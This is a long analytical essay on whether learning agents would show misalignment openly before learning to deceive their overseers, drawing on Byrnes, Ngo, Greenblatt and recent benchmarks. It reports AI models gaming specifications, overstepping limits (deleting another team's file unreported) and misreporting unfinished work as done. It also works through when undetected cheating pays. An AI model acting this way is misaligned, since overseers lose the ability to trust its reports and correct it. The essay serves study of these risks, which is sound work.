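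### Not cheating and not getting caught

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that nearly all the rewards in use today would teach a more capable agent to want to avoid detection. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could record, which is the agent's actions and the state of the world. Game scores and ratings of a language model's answers are behaviorist. A curiosity bonus isn't, because it depends on what is new to the agent. Byrnes thinks human social instincts aren't either, because he believes the brain's reward system responds partly to a person's own thoughts.

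A behaviorist reward can penalize lying only when something detects the lie. "Don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" earn the same reward whenever the developers would catch a lie. They differ only when the developers would miss it, and then lying earns more. Suppose, for example, that an agent gains 1 point by cheating and loses 100 points if caught, and that the developers catch 99% of cheating.

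| What the agent does | Average reward per opportunity |
|---|---|
| Never cheats | 0 |
| Always cheats | 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98 |
| Cheats only when nobody would catch it | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

An agent that cheats selectively does slightly better than one that never cheats, even if the penalty is raised, but it has to predict detection very well. If a share e of the cheating it judges safe is caught, each attempt earns 1 − 100e on average, which is positive only if e is below 1%. If e is 5%, the agent does better by never cheating.

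While the agent is a poor judge of detection, a heavy penalty makes honesty its best policy, so its record will be clean after some early blunders. By the time cheating is worth the risk again, the developers catch less than 1% of it. With a penalty of 2 points, cheating is worth the risk as soon as e falls below a half, and the developers might catch 40% of the attempts. A severe penalty could therefore remove most of the failures that would have warned developers under a mild one, without removing the agent's motive to cheat.

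### Objections to Byrnes's argument

One of the eight objections Byrnes answers is that an agent punished often enough for sneaking will come to dislike sneaking. He replies that people don't work that way. A prisoner caught and punished for several escape attempts has learned which escapes fail, but if a riot later leaves the front door open and a bus waiting outside, he will get on the bus. Byrnes thinks honeypots, fake opportunities that developers set up to see whether an AI will misbehave, would likewise teach an AI to recognize traps without changing what it wants. He still recommends them as a check. Early warning needs only a check, and a weak agent would probably be bad at recognizing traps.

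Two other objections concern the quality of the reward. Developers could train a reward model on many labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, but Byrnes expects that an agent that can fool people would also fool a model trained on their labels. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed making the reward model more capable along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might stop an equally capable agent from going far wrong, but says they won't be perfect, so the agent will still learn that undetected cheating is rewarded.

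The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He accused Byrnes of assuming that the hostile AI has no weaknesses while every helpful one does. In the invented example, Shah's standard means keeping e above 1%, which is demanding but far short of catching everything. Byrnes answered that he was claiming only that the AI would love to escape control if it were sure of getting away with it. He compared it to a small child who enjoys climbing trees and would like to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child on the ground but hard to change what the child wants.

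Both can be right, and the forecast is less reliable whether or not Shah's assistants work. If they do, the agent behaves well while they are watching, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its goals. If they don't, the agent cheats where they can't see it.

Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will know", so training should be more likely to produce the simpler rule. Byrnes points out that a MuZero agent can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. An exception is easy to learn if it brings reward. This is a good reply for an agent that has seen undetected cheating succeed many times, but a weaker one for an agent that has seen it succeed only once or twice.

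The three remaining objections matter less here. One is that training on human feedback hasn't made language models want to launch coups. Byrnes agrees, but thinks this kind of training is too weak to produce such plans. Another is that developers could keep an AI too ignorant to scheme. He accepts this in principle, but doubts that such an AI could do much to protect the world from other AIs. The third is that companies already have good commercial reasons to stop models from cheating. He replies that they will remove obvious lies, such as those of OpenAI's o3, but that he worries about lies that aren't obvious.

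Byrnes admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best available strategy. Ashcraft's neural networks, for example, never learned to betray, although betrayal would have earned more reward. Byrnes has shown which behavior the reward favors, but not how soon an agent would learn it.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Shah's other objection is that each reward covers only what an agent did over some limited period T, so training should favour secret power-seeking only if it brings more reward within T. T is currently short. Shah wanted Byrnes to conclude that behaviorist rewards might produce scheming, not that they are certain to. A related proposal, MONA, trains an AI to care only about immediate approval from its overseers, who do the long-term thinking. Byrnes expects this to limit the AI's abilities too much.

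He also denies that a brain-like AGI's plans would have to fit inside T. His example is his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected T itself to grow to one year or even ten years, because many of the most valuable jobs can't easily be split into short pieces.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent whose goal differs from what its developers reward. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it pursues its goal immediately, earns a poor reward, and is changed by training. If it looks further ahead, it does what the developers reward so that training won't change its goal and it can pursue that goal later. Developers would therefore see the wrong goal during training only if the agent were short-sighted.

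The discount factor in reinforcement learning, γ, gives a rough idea of how far-sighted an agent must be to gain from misleading its observers. The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* used γ = 0.99. At that rate, an agent would gain by behaving well now and misbehaving 1,000 steps later only if the later reward were more than about 23,000 times (1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) as large as the reward for misbehaving now. At γ = 0.9999, it would need to be only about 1.1 times as large. An agent's learned goals may not follow its discount factor this closely, but simple agents with short horizons have little reason to wait.

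To mislead its observers, a far-sighted agent also needs what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about its own situation, such as what supervisors are looking for, how training works and how people will react. An agent with this ability could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a faulty reward only where it expects nobody to notice. Ngo and colleagues think the first attempts may be crude and easy to detect. But penalizing those attempts teaches the agent which misbehaviour goes unnoticed, so supervisors can't easily tell whether a later version has improved or become more subtle. They cite Ofria's organisms as a precursor.

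Their analysis assumes a system that has already learned about the world from pretraining, though they expect something similar for agents that plan with a world model. They also point out that a better world model makes such an agent less clumsy but does not correct a wrong goal, so the agent may pursue that goal more competently.

### A language model that sided with its grader

The best experimental evidence that reinforcement learning can train a system to seek its grader's approval comes from language models. As Apollo Research explains, a model that seeks approval and a model that aims to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards proper behaviour, so observers can't tell them apart by watching them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs.

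Researchers trained models on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, which conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Then they measured how often the model did what each party preferred. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions more often did what the grader preferred.

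All the versions came from one run, so the result shows a change during training, which a comparison of separate models couldn't show. But it is only one run, and vigji looked for the effect in an open model and didn't find it. The method may also stop working eventually. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on LessWrong asked whether it works partly because models haven't yet learned to be suspicious of such documents.

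Siding with the grader gives a model a motive to deceive, though it is not itself deception. The model will be honest as long as the grader rewards honesty and can recognize it.

Some of this should carry over to an agent-first system. Its reward would also come from a grader (a person, a program or a sensor), and it too could earn that reward by satisfying the grader without doing the job. Byrnes expects the pressure to be stronger there, because the system would not start with good habits learned from pretraining on human text.

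An agent that learned only from reward would lack the head start that o3 got from pretraining, so it would have to work out that it had a grader at all. The researchers could change o3's beliefs about its grader by giving it more to read, but that test wouldn't work on an agent that couldn't read. Developers might instead train the agent under a different grader and watch what it did, but that would change its habits as well as its beliefs.

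### Whether open failure has to come first

Lucky passes and trained concealment can occur without an open failure first. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal was hidden from the start of training, and the first program that deleted GenProg's target files immediately got a perfect score. Some failures of agent-first systems would therefore stay hidden even if the agents were far too weak to plan. Developers can find most of these failures by checking something that doesn't affect the training score, as Ofria did when he watched the whole population.

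An agent that starts out knowing nothing about people can't plan to deceive them until it learns that certain behaviour brings a penalty. If its own experience is the only source, it learns this by misbehaving and getting caught. Some person or program must have detected each of those offences, so a record should exist. This is the strongest reason to expect open failure before planned deception, and it applies even to an intelligent agent if it has no other source of knowledge about its overseers.

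An agent that had recordings of people, or that watched developers correct a different agent, might learn to mislead its observers without ever getting caught itself. Other agents will very probably fail openly first, but how many times depends on how much they learn from each mistake. Trazzi's agent needed something like a thousand episodes, with many failed attacks, to learn when an attack was safe. A brain-like AGI that learned as efficiently as a person might need only a handful.

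Those few offences would also come early, when the agent was making all kinds of other mistakes. They might be no worse than the rudeness in Armstrong's story, and a developer could easily take them for clumsiness.

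## Estimating how long the weak stage would last

Developers might mistake an agent's first offence for clumsiness, but similar offences in dozens of training runs would be harder to explain that way. The longer agents stay weak, the more runs developers can observe. Researchers' estimates of how long that stage would last range from under a week to about a decade, partly because they measure from different starting points.

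### Byrnes's case for a short stage

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the companion to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates how long brain-like AGI would take to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He counts it as seemingly irrelevant until many people see it as a path to AGI, or until it does intellectual work that language models can't. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses the transition would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. He says that in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, language models take millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap.

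He expects this mainly because he thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm. Language models could do a lot early on because they copied human text, but an agent that learns for itself can't do impressive intellectual work until nearly every part of the algorithm is in place. By then, he argues, its builders are almost finished. They could take the agent past human level with more neurons, faster chips and many cooperating copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

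Language models look like a counterexample, since many people attribute their progress to many algorithmic improvements made over years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes calls that account somewhat misleading. To the extent that it's true, he thinks it's because language models depend so heavily on data and computing power, and he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to share that dependence.

He also expects training to be cheap and fast. Getting from random settings to the level of a human adult might take a couple of weeks on about ten Nvidia H100 chips. Compressing twenty years of development into two weeks is a speed-up of about 520 times. If the agent developed at an even pace, it would get through the equivalent of its first five years in three and a half days.

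Byrnes expects hardly anyone outside the laboratory to use these systems before they become superintelligent. Language models would do almost everything better while these systems were weak. Because training would be cheap, the developers would also be under little pressure to earn revenue, and an engineer preparing the current version for customers could instead be building a much better one. Byrnes allows that an early version might have profitable uses in robotics. Otherwise, only the developers could see a failure, and he thinks superintelligence may arrive before they have finished testing.

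Byrnes's estimates are closer to the length of time in which warnings could come from systems that people already took seriously. They don't limit the weak stage to two years. Byrnes starts counting when the technology becomes impressive, but some agents in simple simulations were already visibly pursuing wrong goals in the 1990s. The weak stage could also end well before superintelligence, as soon as an agent can reliably mislead its developers.

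### AlphaZero's four hours

Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which started from random moves. He argues that it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports how long each training run lasted and when AlphaZero overtook a leading program in each game.

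| Game | Program it overtook | Time to overtake it | Full training run | Games played against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for the next twenty years, so Stockfish was already much stronger than any human player. AlphaZero therefore passed through the full range of human chess skill in less than four hours. Anyone who wanted to observe its weak play had to watch during those hours or use saved copies later.

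The time was so short partly because DeepMind used a lot of hardware. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, and four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one. Developers who wanted a longer look at a weak agent could train it on fewer chips. Byrnes doubts they would, because anyone facing a year-long run could spend a few months speeding up the algorithm and then finish much sooner.

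The four hours also don't include the time it took to invent the algorithm. Researchers had been building weaker chess programs that learned from play for at least 22 years before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues list several of them. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a standard program. KnightCap reached human master level in 2000. Meep won 13 of 15 games against international masters in 2009, and Giraffe played at about international master level in 2015.

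That history supports Byrnes's critics, since weaker versions came first and observers had two decades to study them. But it also supports Byrnes. According to Silver and colleagues, programs that judged positions with neural networks had never been able to compete with engines whose rules people had written by hand. Someone who cared only about the best chess program could have ignored the neural-network programs until 2017. Byrnes predicts that people who care only about the most capable AI could likewise ignore brain-like AGI until it overtakes language models.

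### Weaker versions usually come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known argument for a slower transition. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody usually builds it first. If the technology is as valuable as AGI, the slightly worse version will already change the world. By the time anyone built a superintelligence, people would have used nearly as capable AIs for a while and seen some of them fail.

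Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, but gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

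The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied Christiano's argument to brain-like AGI in comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first working version to be inefficient and need enormous computing power. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple algorithm must be quick to perfect. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's models.

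Greenblatt also interprets the Go results differently from Byrnes. Between about the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised its skill by two to four standard deviations of human players' skill. On that basis, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

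For general AI, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power around the level of the best humans. If that rate held for the full 5.5 standard deviations, the gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power, so a project that started on ten chips would need almost 400,000. Greenblatt concedes that developers could scale up fairly fast, since the data centres built for language models would still exist.

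His own forecast for the transition is six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. He gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. His forecast overlaps with Byrnes's 0 to 2 years, though they aren't timing quite the same thing. Someone who trusted both equally might reasonably expect the transition to take a few months to a few years.

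### Mixing in human data

Greenblatt also argues that developers would combine the new algorithm with imitation of human data, because this would produce useful results sooner. They wouldn't have to limit imitation just because brains may imitate less than language models do. The new systems would then improve gradually from the level of existing language models.

Byrnes replies with an example in which Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks him what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her understanding them. He therefore expects a system with imitation mixed in to be no better than a language model, and probably worse. His estimate covers only the time after a system starts doing impressive things that language models can't, so these hybrids wouldn't count against it.

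Greenblatt's smoother path might last for years and give developers many systems to examine. But hybrids that began with human text wouldn't be agent-first, and they could start hiding a wrong goal sooner, a drawback for early warning that neither of them mentions.

Another commenter argued that AI progress would be gradual because evolution improves a design in small steps and keeps the ones that help. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, 20 innovations, each should have been useful before the next arrived. An AI with only some of them might be extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person. One reply was that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might find that nothing works until the last piece is in.

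Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of the innovations would be worse than a language model, so nobody would find it impressive. But an unimpressive agent could still provide a warning of misalignment. Few people would buy an AI about as clever as a monkey, but it could still steal food from a simulated kitchen whenever its keeper left the room. If partial versions of the algorithm work at all, their builders could learn a lot from them.

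Seth Herd, who has worked on computer models of the brain and agrees with Byrnes about much of how it works, hopes that brain-like AI systems "learn badly before they learn well". He thinks most people worry only about things that are immediate and obviously important, so watching a machine teach itself might alarm them in time. He asked Byrnes to consider whether these systems would work badly for a good while first. Byrnes agreed that they would, but said that this period had already lasted for decades. He thinks researchers will make the algorithm efficient while they are still testing it in toy models, so it will need little more work by the time it does anything important.

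So Byrnes and Herd both expect a long period of bad learning, but they disagree about whether it would alarm anyone. Herd's hope depends on an agent that learns slowly but is already impressive enough to get attention, and Byrnes thinks almost no such agents will exist.

### Knowing when the weak stage has ended

Even developers who watched closely might not know how capable their agent had become. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that gaining it brings a jump in capabilities. On this view, a weak general intelligence, at or below human level, would behave much like a very capable system without general intelligence. By the time its behaviour made the difference obvious, it would probably already be dangerous. Developers could detect the change earlier only with much better tools for examining the system's internal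 workings.

One possible test is to train an AI on everything people knew up to a certain date, then check whether it can make the discoveries of the following years. Ruthenis doubts this would work. If the period is short, the AI could succeed by combining facts that were already known, but not all to the same person. If the period runs from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail the test too. A period in between may be suitable, but Ruthenis doesn't know how to find it.

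A critic suggested removing an entire scientific field from the training data and giving the AI the problems that had motivated the field. The critic also pointed out that a property can be all-or-nothing while the abilities behind it grow steadily. Water boils at a definite temperature, but a thermometer shows it getting hotter beforehand. If general intelligence is like that, developers could track the underlying abilities even if they couldn't identify the exact moment an agent became general.

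Developers can notice that an agent has the wrong goal without settling whether it is generally intelligent. Ruthenis's claim is a bigger problem at the end of the weak stage. Good behaviour is reassuring only if the agent couldn't fake it, so developers need to know when the agent gains that ability.

Byrnes adds that they might miss it because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its developers had tested it. If a test on Monday showed that the agent couldn't predict what its overseers would notice, that result might be out of date by Friday, even if nobody had trained a new version.

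### How many chances developers would get

A simple model shows why the length of the stage matters so much. Suppose developers start a new training run every two weeks, in line with Byrnes's guess about training time, and suppose each run has a 10% chance of showing an unmistakable failure, one that nobody could put down to clumsiness. The 10% is made up for illustration. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in n runs is

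P = 1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ.

Two years is enough time for 52 two-week runs in sequence. If each run has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵², or about 99.6%. With four runs, it is 34%. If a single run goes all the way from irrelevance to superintelligence, as Byrnes thinks possible, it is 10%. His range of 0 to 2 years therefore includes cases where a warning is almost certain and cases where there would probably be none.

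Real training runs wouldn't be independent, because the same team would probably reuse its algorithm, reward function and training environment. For example, another 52 runs in CoinRun would very likely have produced 52 more agents that ran to the right and seemed to work until somebody moved the coin.

Suppose half of all possible designs have a flaw that shows in 20% of runs, while the other half have a flaw that never shows in the team's environment. The team doesn't know which kind it has. The first run still has a 10% chance of showing a failure, but the chance of having seen at least one failure levels off at 50% as runs accumulate, because further runs can't reveal a flaw that the environment never exposes. In a more extreme case, one design in ten fails visibly in every run and the other nine never do, so the first run shows which kind the team has and the remaining 51 add no information.

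| Number of runs | Independent runs | Half of designs show their flaw in 20% of runs, the rest never | One design in ten always shows its flaw, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| 52 | 99.6% | 50% | 10% |

Cheap training would let a team run hundreds of copies at once, but copies of one design would mostly produce the same evidence. Changing the reward or the environment between runs would help more, as would having other teams with their own designs. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a brain-like AGI once the algorithm is known. In the middle case of the table, if ten groups chose their designs independently and each ran plenty of tests, the chance that at least one would see a failure is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. But a group that saw a failure might not be the one about to build a superintelligence.

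The model also treats the chance of failure as fixed, though it would probably rise and then fall. The first few agents might be too incompetent to pursue any goal recognizably, and the last few might hide what they were doing. If only eight of the 52 runs fell between those stages, the chance of at least one unmistakable failure would be 57%, even if the runs were independent. Two years of work could therefore include only a few months in which the agents' behavior was informative.

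### How quickly people respond

A warning also has to come early enough to act on. If each run independently had a 10% chance of showing a failure, the chance of having seen at least one would pass 50% at the seventh run, 14 weeks in. In a two-year stage, that would leave about 90 weeks to respond. If the stage lasted only eight weeks, even a failure in the first run would leave six.

The history of specification gaming suggests that six weeks isn't much time. OpenAI described the circling boat in December 2016, and the first systematic study of how such failures change as agents become more capable, by Pan and colleagues, appeared in January 2022. That gap of five years is two and a half times Byrnes's upper estimate. Counting from the bicycle-riding agent of 1998, the gap is more than 23 years.

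Nobody was in a hurry during that time, though. A boat going in circles in a video game was harmless, and relatively few people worked on AI safety in 2016. Researchers who had just watched a powerful agent deceive its operators would presumably move faster. The experiments could also be quick. Testing nine faulty rewards on agents of five sizes would take 45 runs. If each run took two weeks on ten chips, a team with 450 chips could finish them all in two weeks. Most of the five years went by before anyone ran the experiment, so a team that had designed its experiments in advance could save most of that time.

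Correcting the reward in a single project is much quicker. A team that found its agent exploiting a loophole could change the reward and see the result of the next run two weeks later, so it could repeat this several times even if the weak stage lasted only a few months. Finding out whether the new agent has a better goal or has merely stopped showing the old one takes longer, and getting rival groups to act on the answer takes longer still.

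Developers could also slow down on purpose. Byrnes thinks this would require one group, or several working together, to have a large lead, keep the algorithm secret, and use the lead for testing. Even then, he expects the delay to last months at best. That would still help if the stage might otherwise be over in weeks. In the model, adding six months to a stage of four independent runs would raise the chance of an unmistakable failure from 34% to about 83%.

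### Whether the weak stage has already begun

Agent-first systems as a group entered the weak stage decades ago. Researchers still train little-known reinforcement-learning agents in games and simulators, and can study their failures without waiting for a more powerful successor.

Byrnes's description of the years before a breakthrough fits this quite well. He expects the technology to be obscure until shortly before superintelligence, good for toy demonstrations and a few niche products. He compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of computing that beats a few benchmarks and has enthusiastic supporters, but that most people ignore. He argues that safety researchers should have their plans and sealed test environments ready during this period or earlier.

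But on his account nobody has yet found the brain's algorithm, so MuZero and Dreamer are related to the future system but are not early versions of it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that experimenting on weak AIs makes their successors safer only if the successors pose similar dangers.

Today's agents and their successors probably share some dangers. A faulty reward has the same loopholes whatever algorithm the agent uses, so developers can look for them with the agents they already have. But today's agents are a much worse guide to how soon a successor would begin to mislead people. AlphaZero played millions of games to master chess, so agents like it can't show how few times a more efficient learner would have to get caught before it learned to hide what it was doing.

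## Comparing language models, which learned knowledge first

Language models learned about people before anyone trained them to pursue goals, and by late 2026 they had a long record of misbehaviour. An agent-first successor would improve the chances of early warning only if its wrong goals were easier to see than theirs. That condition is hard to meet, because researchers have already caught language models cheating thousands of times.

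### How crude the failures are

A language model has behaved much like the circling boat. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which includes the task with the absent supervisor, also has a task called Boat Race, in which an agent earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles but its designers want it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the tasks into text and gave them to four language models without extra training. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and continued after its written reasoning mentioned that it had been going back and forth.

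Part of this was confusion. The prompt contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, so GPT-5-mini had to guess what the game was for. It averaged 9.4 points by looping, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1. But when Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models on the score, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters both learned to loop consistently. They earned about 22 points, while their hidden score for completing laps ended near zero out of a possible 50. On another map, the smaller models learned to walk into water, probably because they mistook it for the goal. They also lost fewer points by drowning early than by wandering. A language model's knowledge evidently doesn't prevent failures as crude as those of the old agents.

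Failures in office work are harder to spot. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers didn't intend. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

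Anyone who opened the empty file could catch that. Gaming would be harder to spot in another setting, where a customer service bot was supposed to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured whether it left the link out more often with angry customers than with friendly ones. One missing link looks like a slip, so an observer would have to compare many conversations to find the pattern. Every frontier model in the study gamed its instructions at least occasionally in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

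Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes even smoother failures, mostly by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks the models often stopped early, skipped the tricky parts and reported success, sometimes with a column of tick marks. When the author asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. The author gives models unusually hard tasks and lets them run alone for a long time, so most users would see less of this. The post attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits that training rewarded, not to a coherent hostile goal or deliberate sabotage. It also suggests that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well.

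The newest models cheat at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gave Gray Swan's figures for several others, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

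Developers testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on such tasks would see the problem almost immediately. With GPT-6.2 Astra, they would have to check about 125 runs, on average, to find one case. An agent-first system in its weak stage would probably be more like Gemini 3.8 Flash, with failures as obvious as drowning rather than hidden in a polished report.

### The argument that language agents are safer

Some philosophers expected language models to have fewer wrong goals to reveal. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and act, and that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. They argue that these language agents ease three problems that affect reinforcement-learning agents.

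- **Faulty rewards.** Users state the goal in words, so nobody has to turn it into a formula.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests came to collect keys for their own sake. A language agent that knows keys are for opening chests should collect only as many as it needs.
- **Unreadable reasoning.** People can read the stored plans and predict the agent's behaviour from its apparent beliefs and desires, much as they predict one another's.

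Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this should lower estimates of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by about a factor of ten. One estimate they discuss is roughly 10%, which their argument would lower to about 1%.

One reader of an online draft objected that a program could store the opposite of every instruction and reverse it on reading, so that the text didn't mean what it appeared to mean. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that anyone who knew how the program worked could translate it. They also argued that the language model inside the agent couldn't pursue a secret plan, because it wouldn't detect that its answers were steering an agent, it would retain nothing after each call, and people could read anything it wrote to memory. The reader answered that a capable model could infer its situation from the prompt and work out the same plan afresh on every call without writing it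 down.

The more damaging objection was that developers would train the language model on outcomes to get better results, which would make it more like AlphaGo and might push its reasoning away from plain English. Another reader expected trouble even if developers rewarded individual reasoning steps instead, because agents might learn to behave like consultants who mainly want applause for the presentation. Redwood Research's post describes habits much like this.

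Developers have since trained on outcomes at scale, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could test the objection. They compared four pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after it was trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Much of that training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained this way.

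Skill accounts for some of the increase, because a few of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Still, the experimenters had chosen exploits that needed little ability, and the result fits what Højmark and colleagues found in o3. Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in nearly all of them, but a developer can only forbid exploits that somebody has thought of.

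### What Byrnes concedes

Byrnes expects agent-first systems to be ruthless, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he agrees with most alignment researchers about current language models, finding it implausible that their niceness is merely a front for scheming. People who are kind in a model's training texts usually don't turn on one another as soon as circumstances change. Pretraining copies this whole pattern, so a model that behaves kindly will mostly keep doing so even then.

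Training on human ratings then removes much of the rude and incoherent behaviour. Raters would approve of both lasting kindness and kindness that would give way to betrayal at the first good opportunity, so Byrnes expects the ratio between them to stay about the same. He thinks outcome-based training shifts the ratio towards betrayal, because it favours whatever succeeds. He compares this trade-off to an exchange rate, since developers gain competence but make the ratio worse. Fixing buggy training tasks would let them gain the same competence with a smaller shift, but he doesn't know whether they could ever avoid the shift entirely.

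He thinks a brain-like AGI would have no favourable ratio to start with, because it wouldn't imitate human text. Its programmers could create one only by writing a reward that made the AGI value kindness for its own sake, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He also expects the literal-minded failures of the 2010s to return, because the reward would be code rather than a request in English.

If he is right, developers of an agent-first system would have more wrong goals to find. That would mean more possible warnings, but developers could still miss them.

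### Knowing about tests and observers

Language models are trained on text about exams, inspectors and cover-ups before they get their first task, but they don't always use this knowledge. In the absent-supervisor task, all four of the larger models preferred the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

The average scores below help explain what happened after reinforcement learning. The agent's own score includes the 30-point penalty only when an episode is supervised, which is half the time, while a hidden score includes it whether or not the episode is supervised. If reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses one, a seven-step shortcut and a nine-step detour would give these averages.

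| Policy | Agent's score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortcut | 28 | 13 |
| Takes it only when the supervisor is absent | 42 | 27 |
| Never takes it | 41 | 41 |

GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 and 13.4, so it was breaking the rule even with the supervisor present. Among the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 and 10 in two of three runs, which also fits that behavior. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe it as still locked into the exploit, but those scores fit a model that takes the shortcut mainly when the supervisor is away. In that case, training would have turned a visible failure into one that the supervisor would miss. However, A2C and Rainbow learned the same behavior without any knowledge of supervisors, so what the language model had learned from text may not have helped it.

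There is better evidence that language models recognize tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models wrote, in extremely rare cases, that they might be in an evaluation, but a model can also suspect a test without writing it down. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such suspicions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognizing them.

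Models also mislead people afterwards. In security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules or exceeded the permitted scope. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026), all five models cheated, and when asked about it later, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

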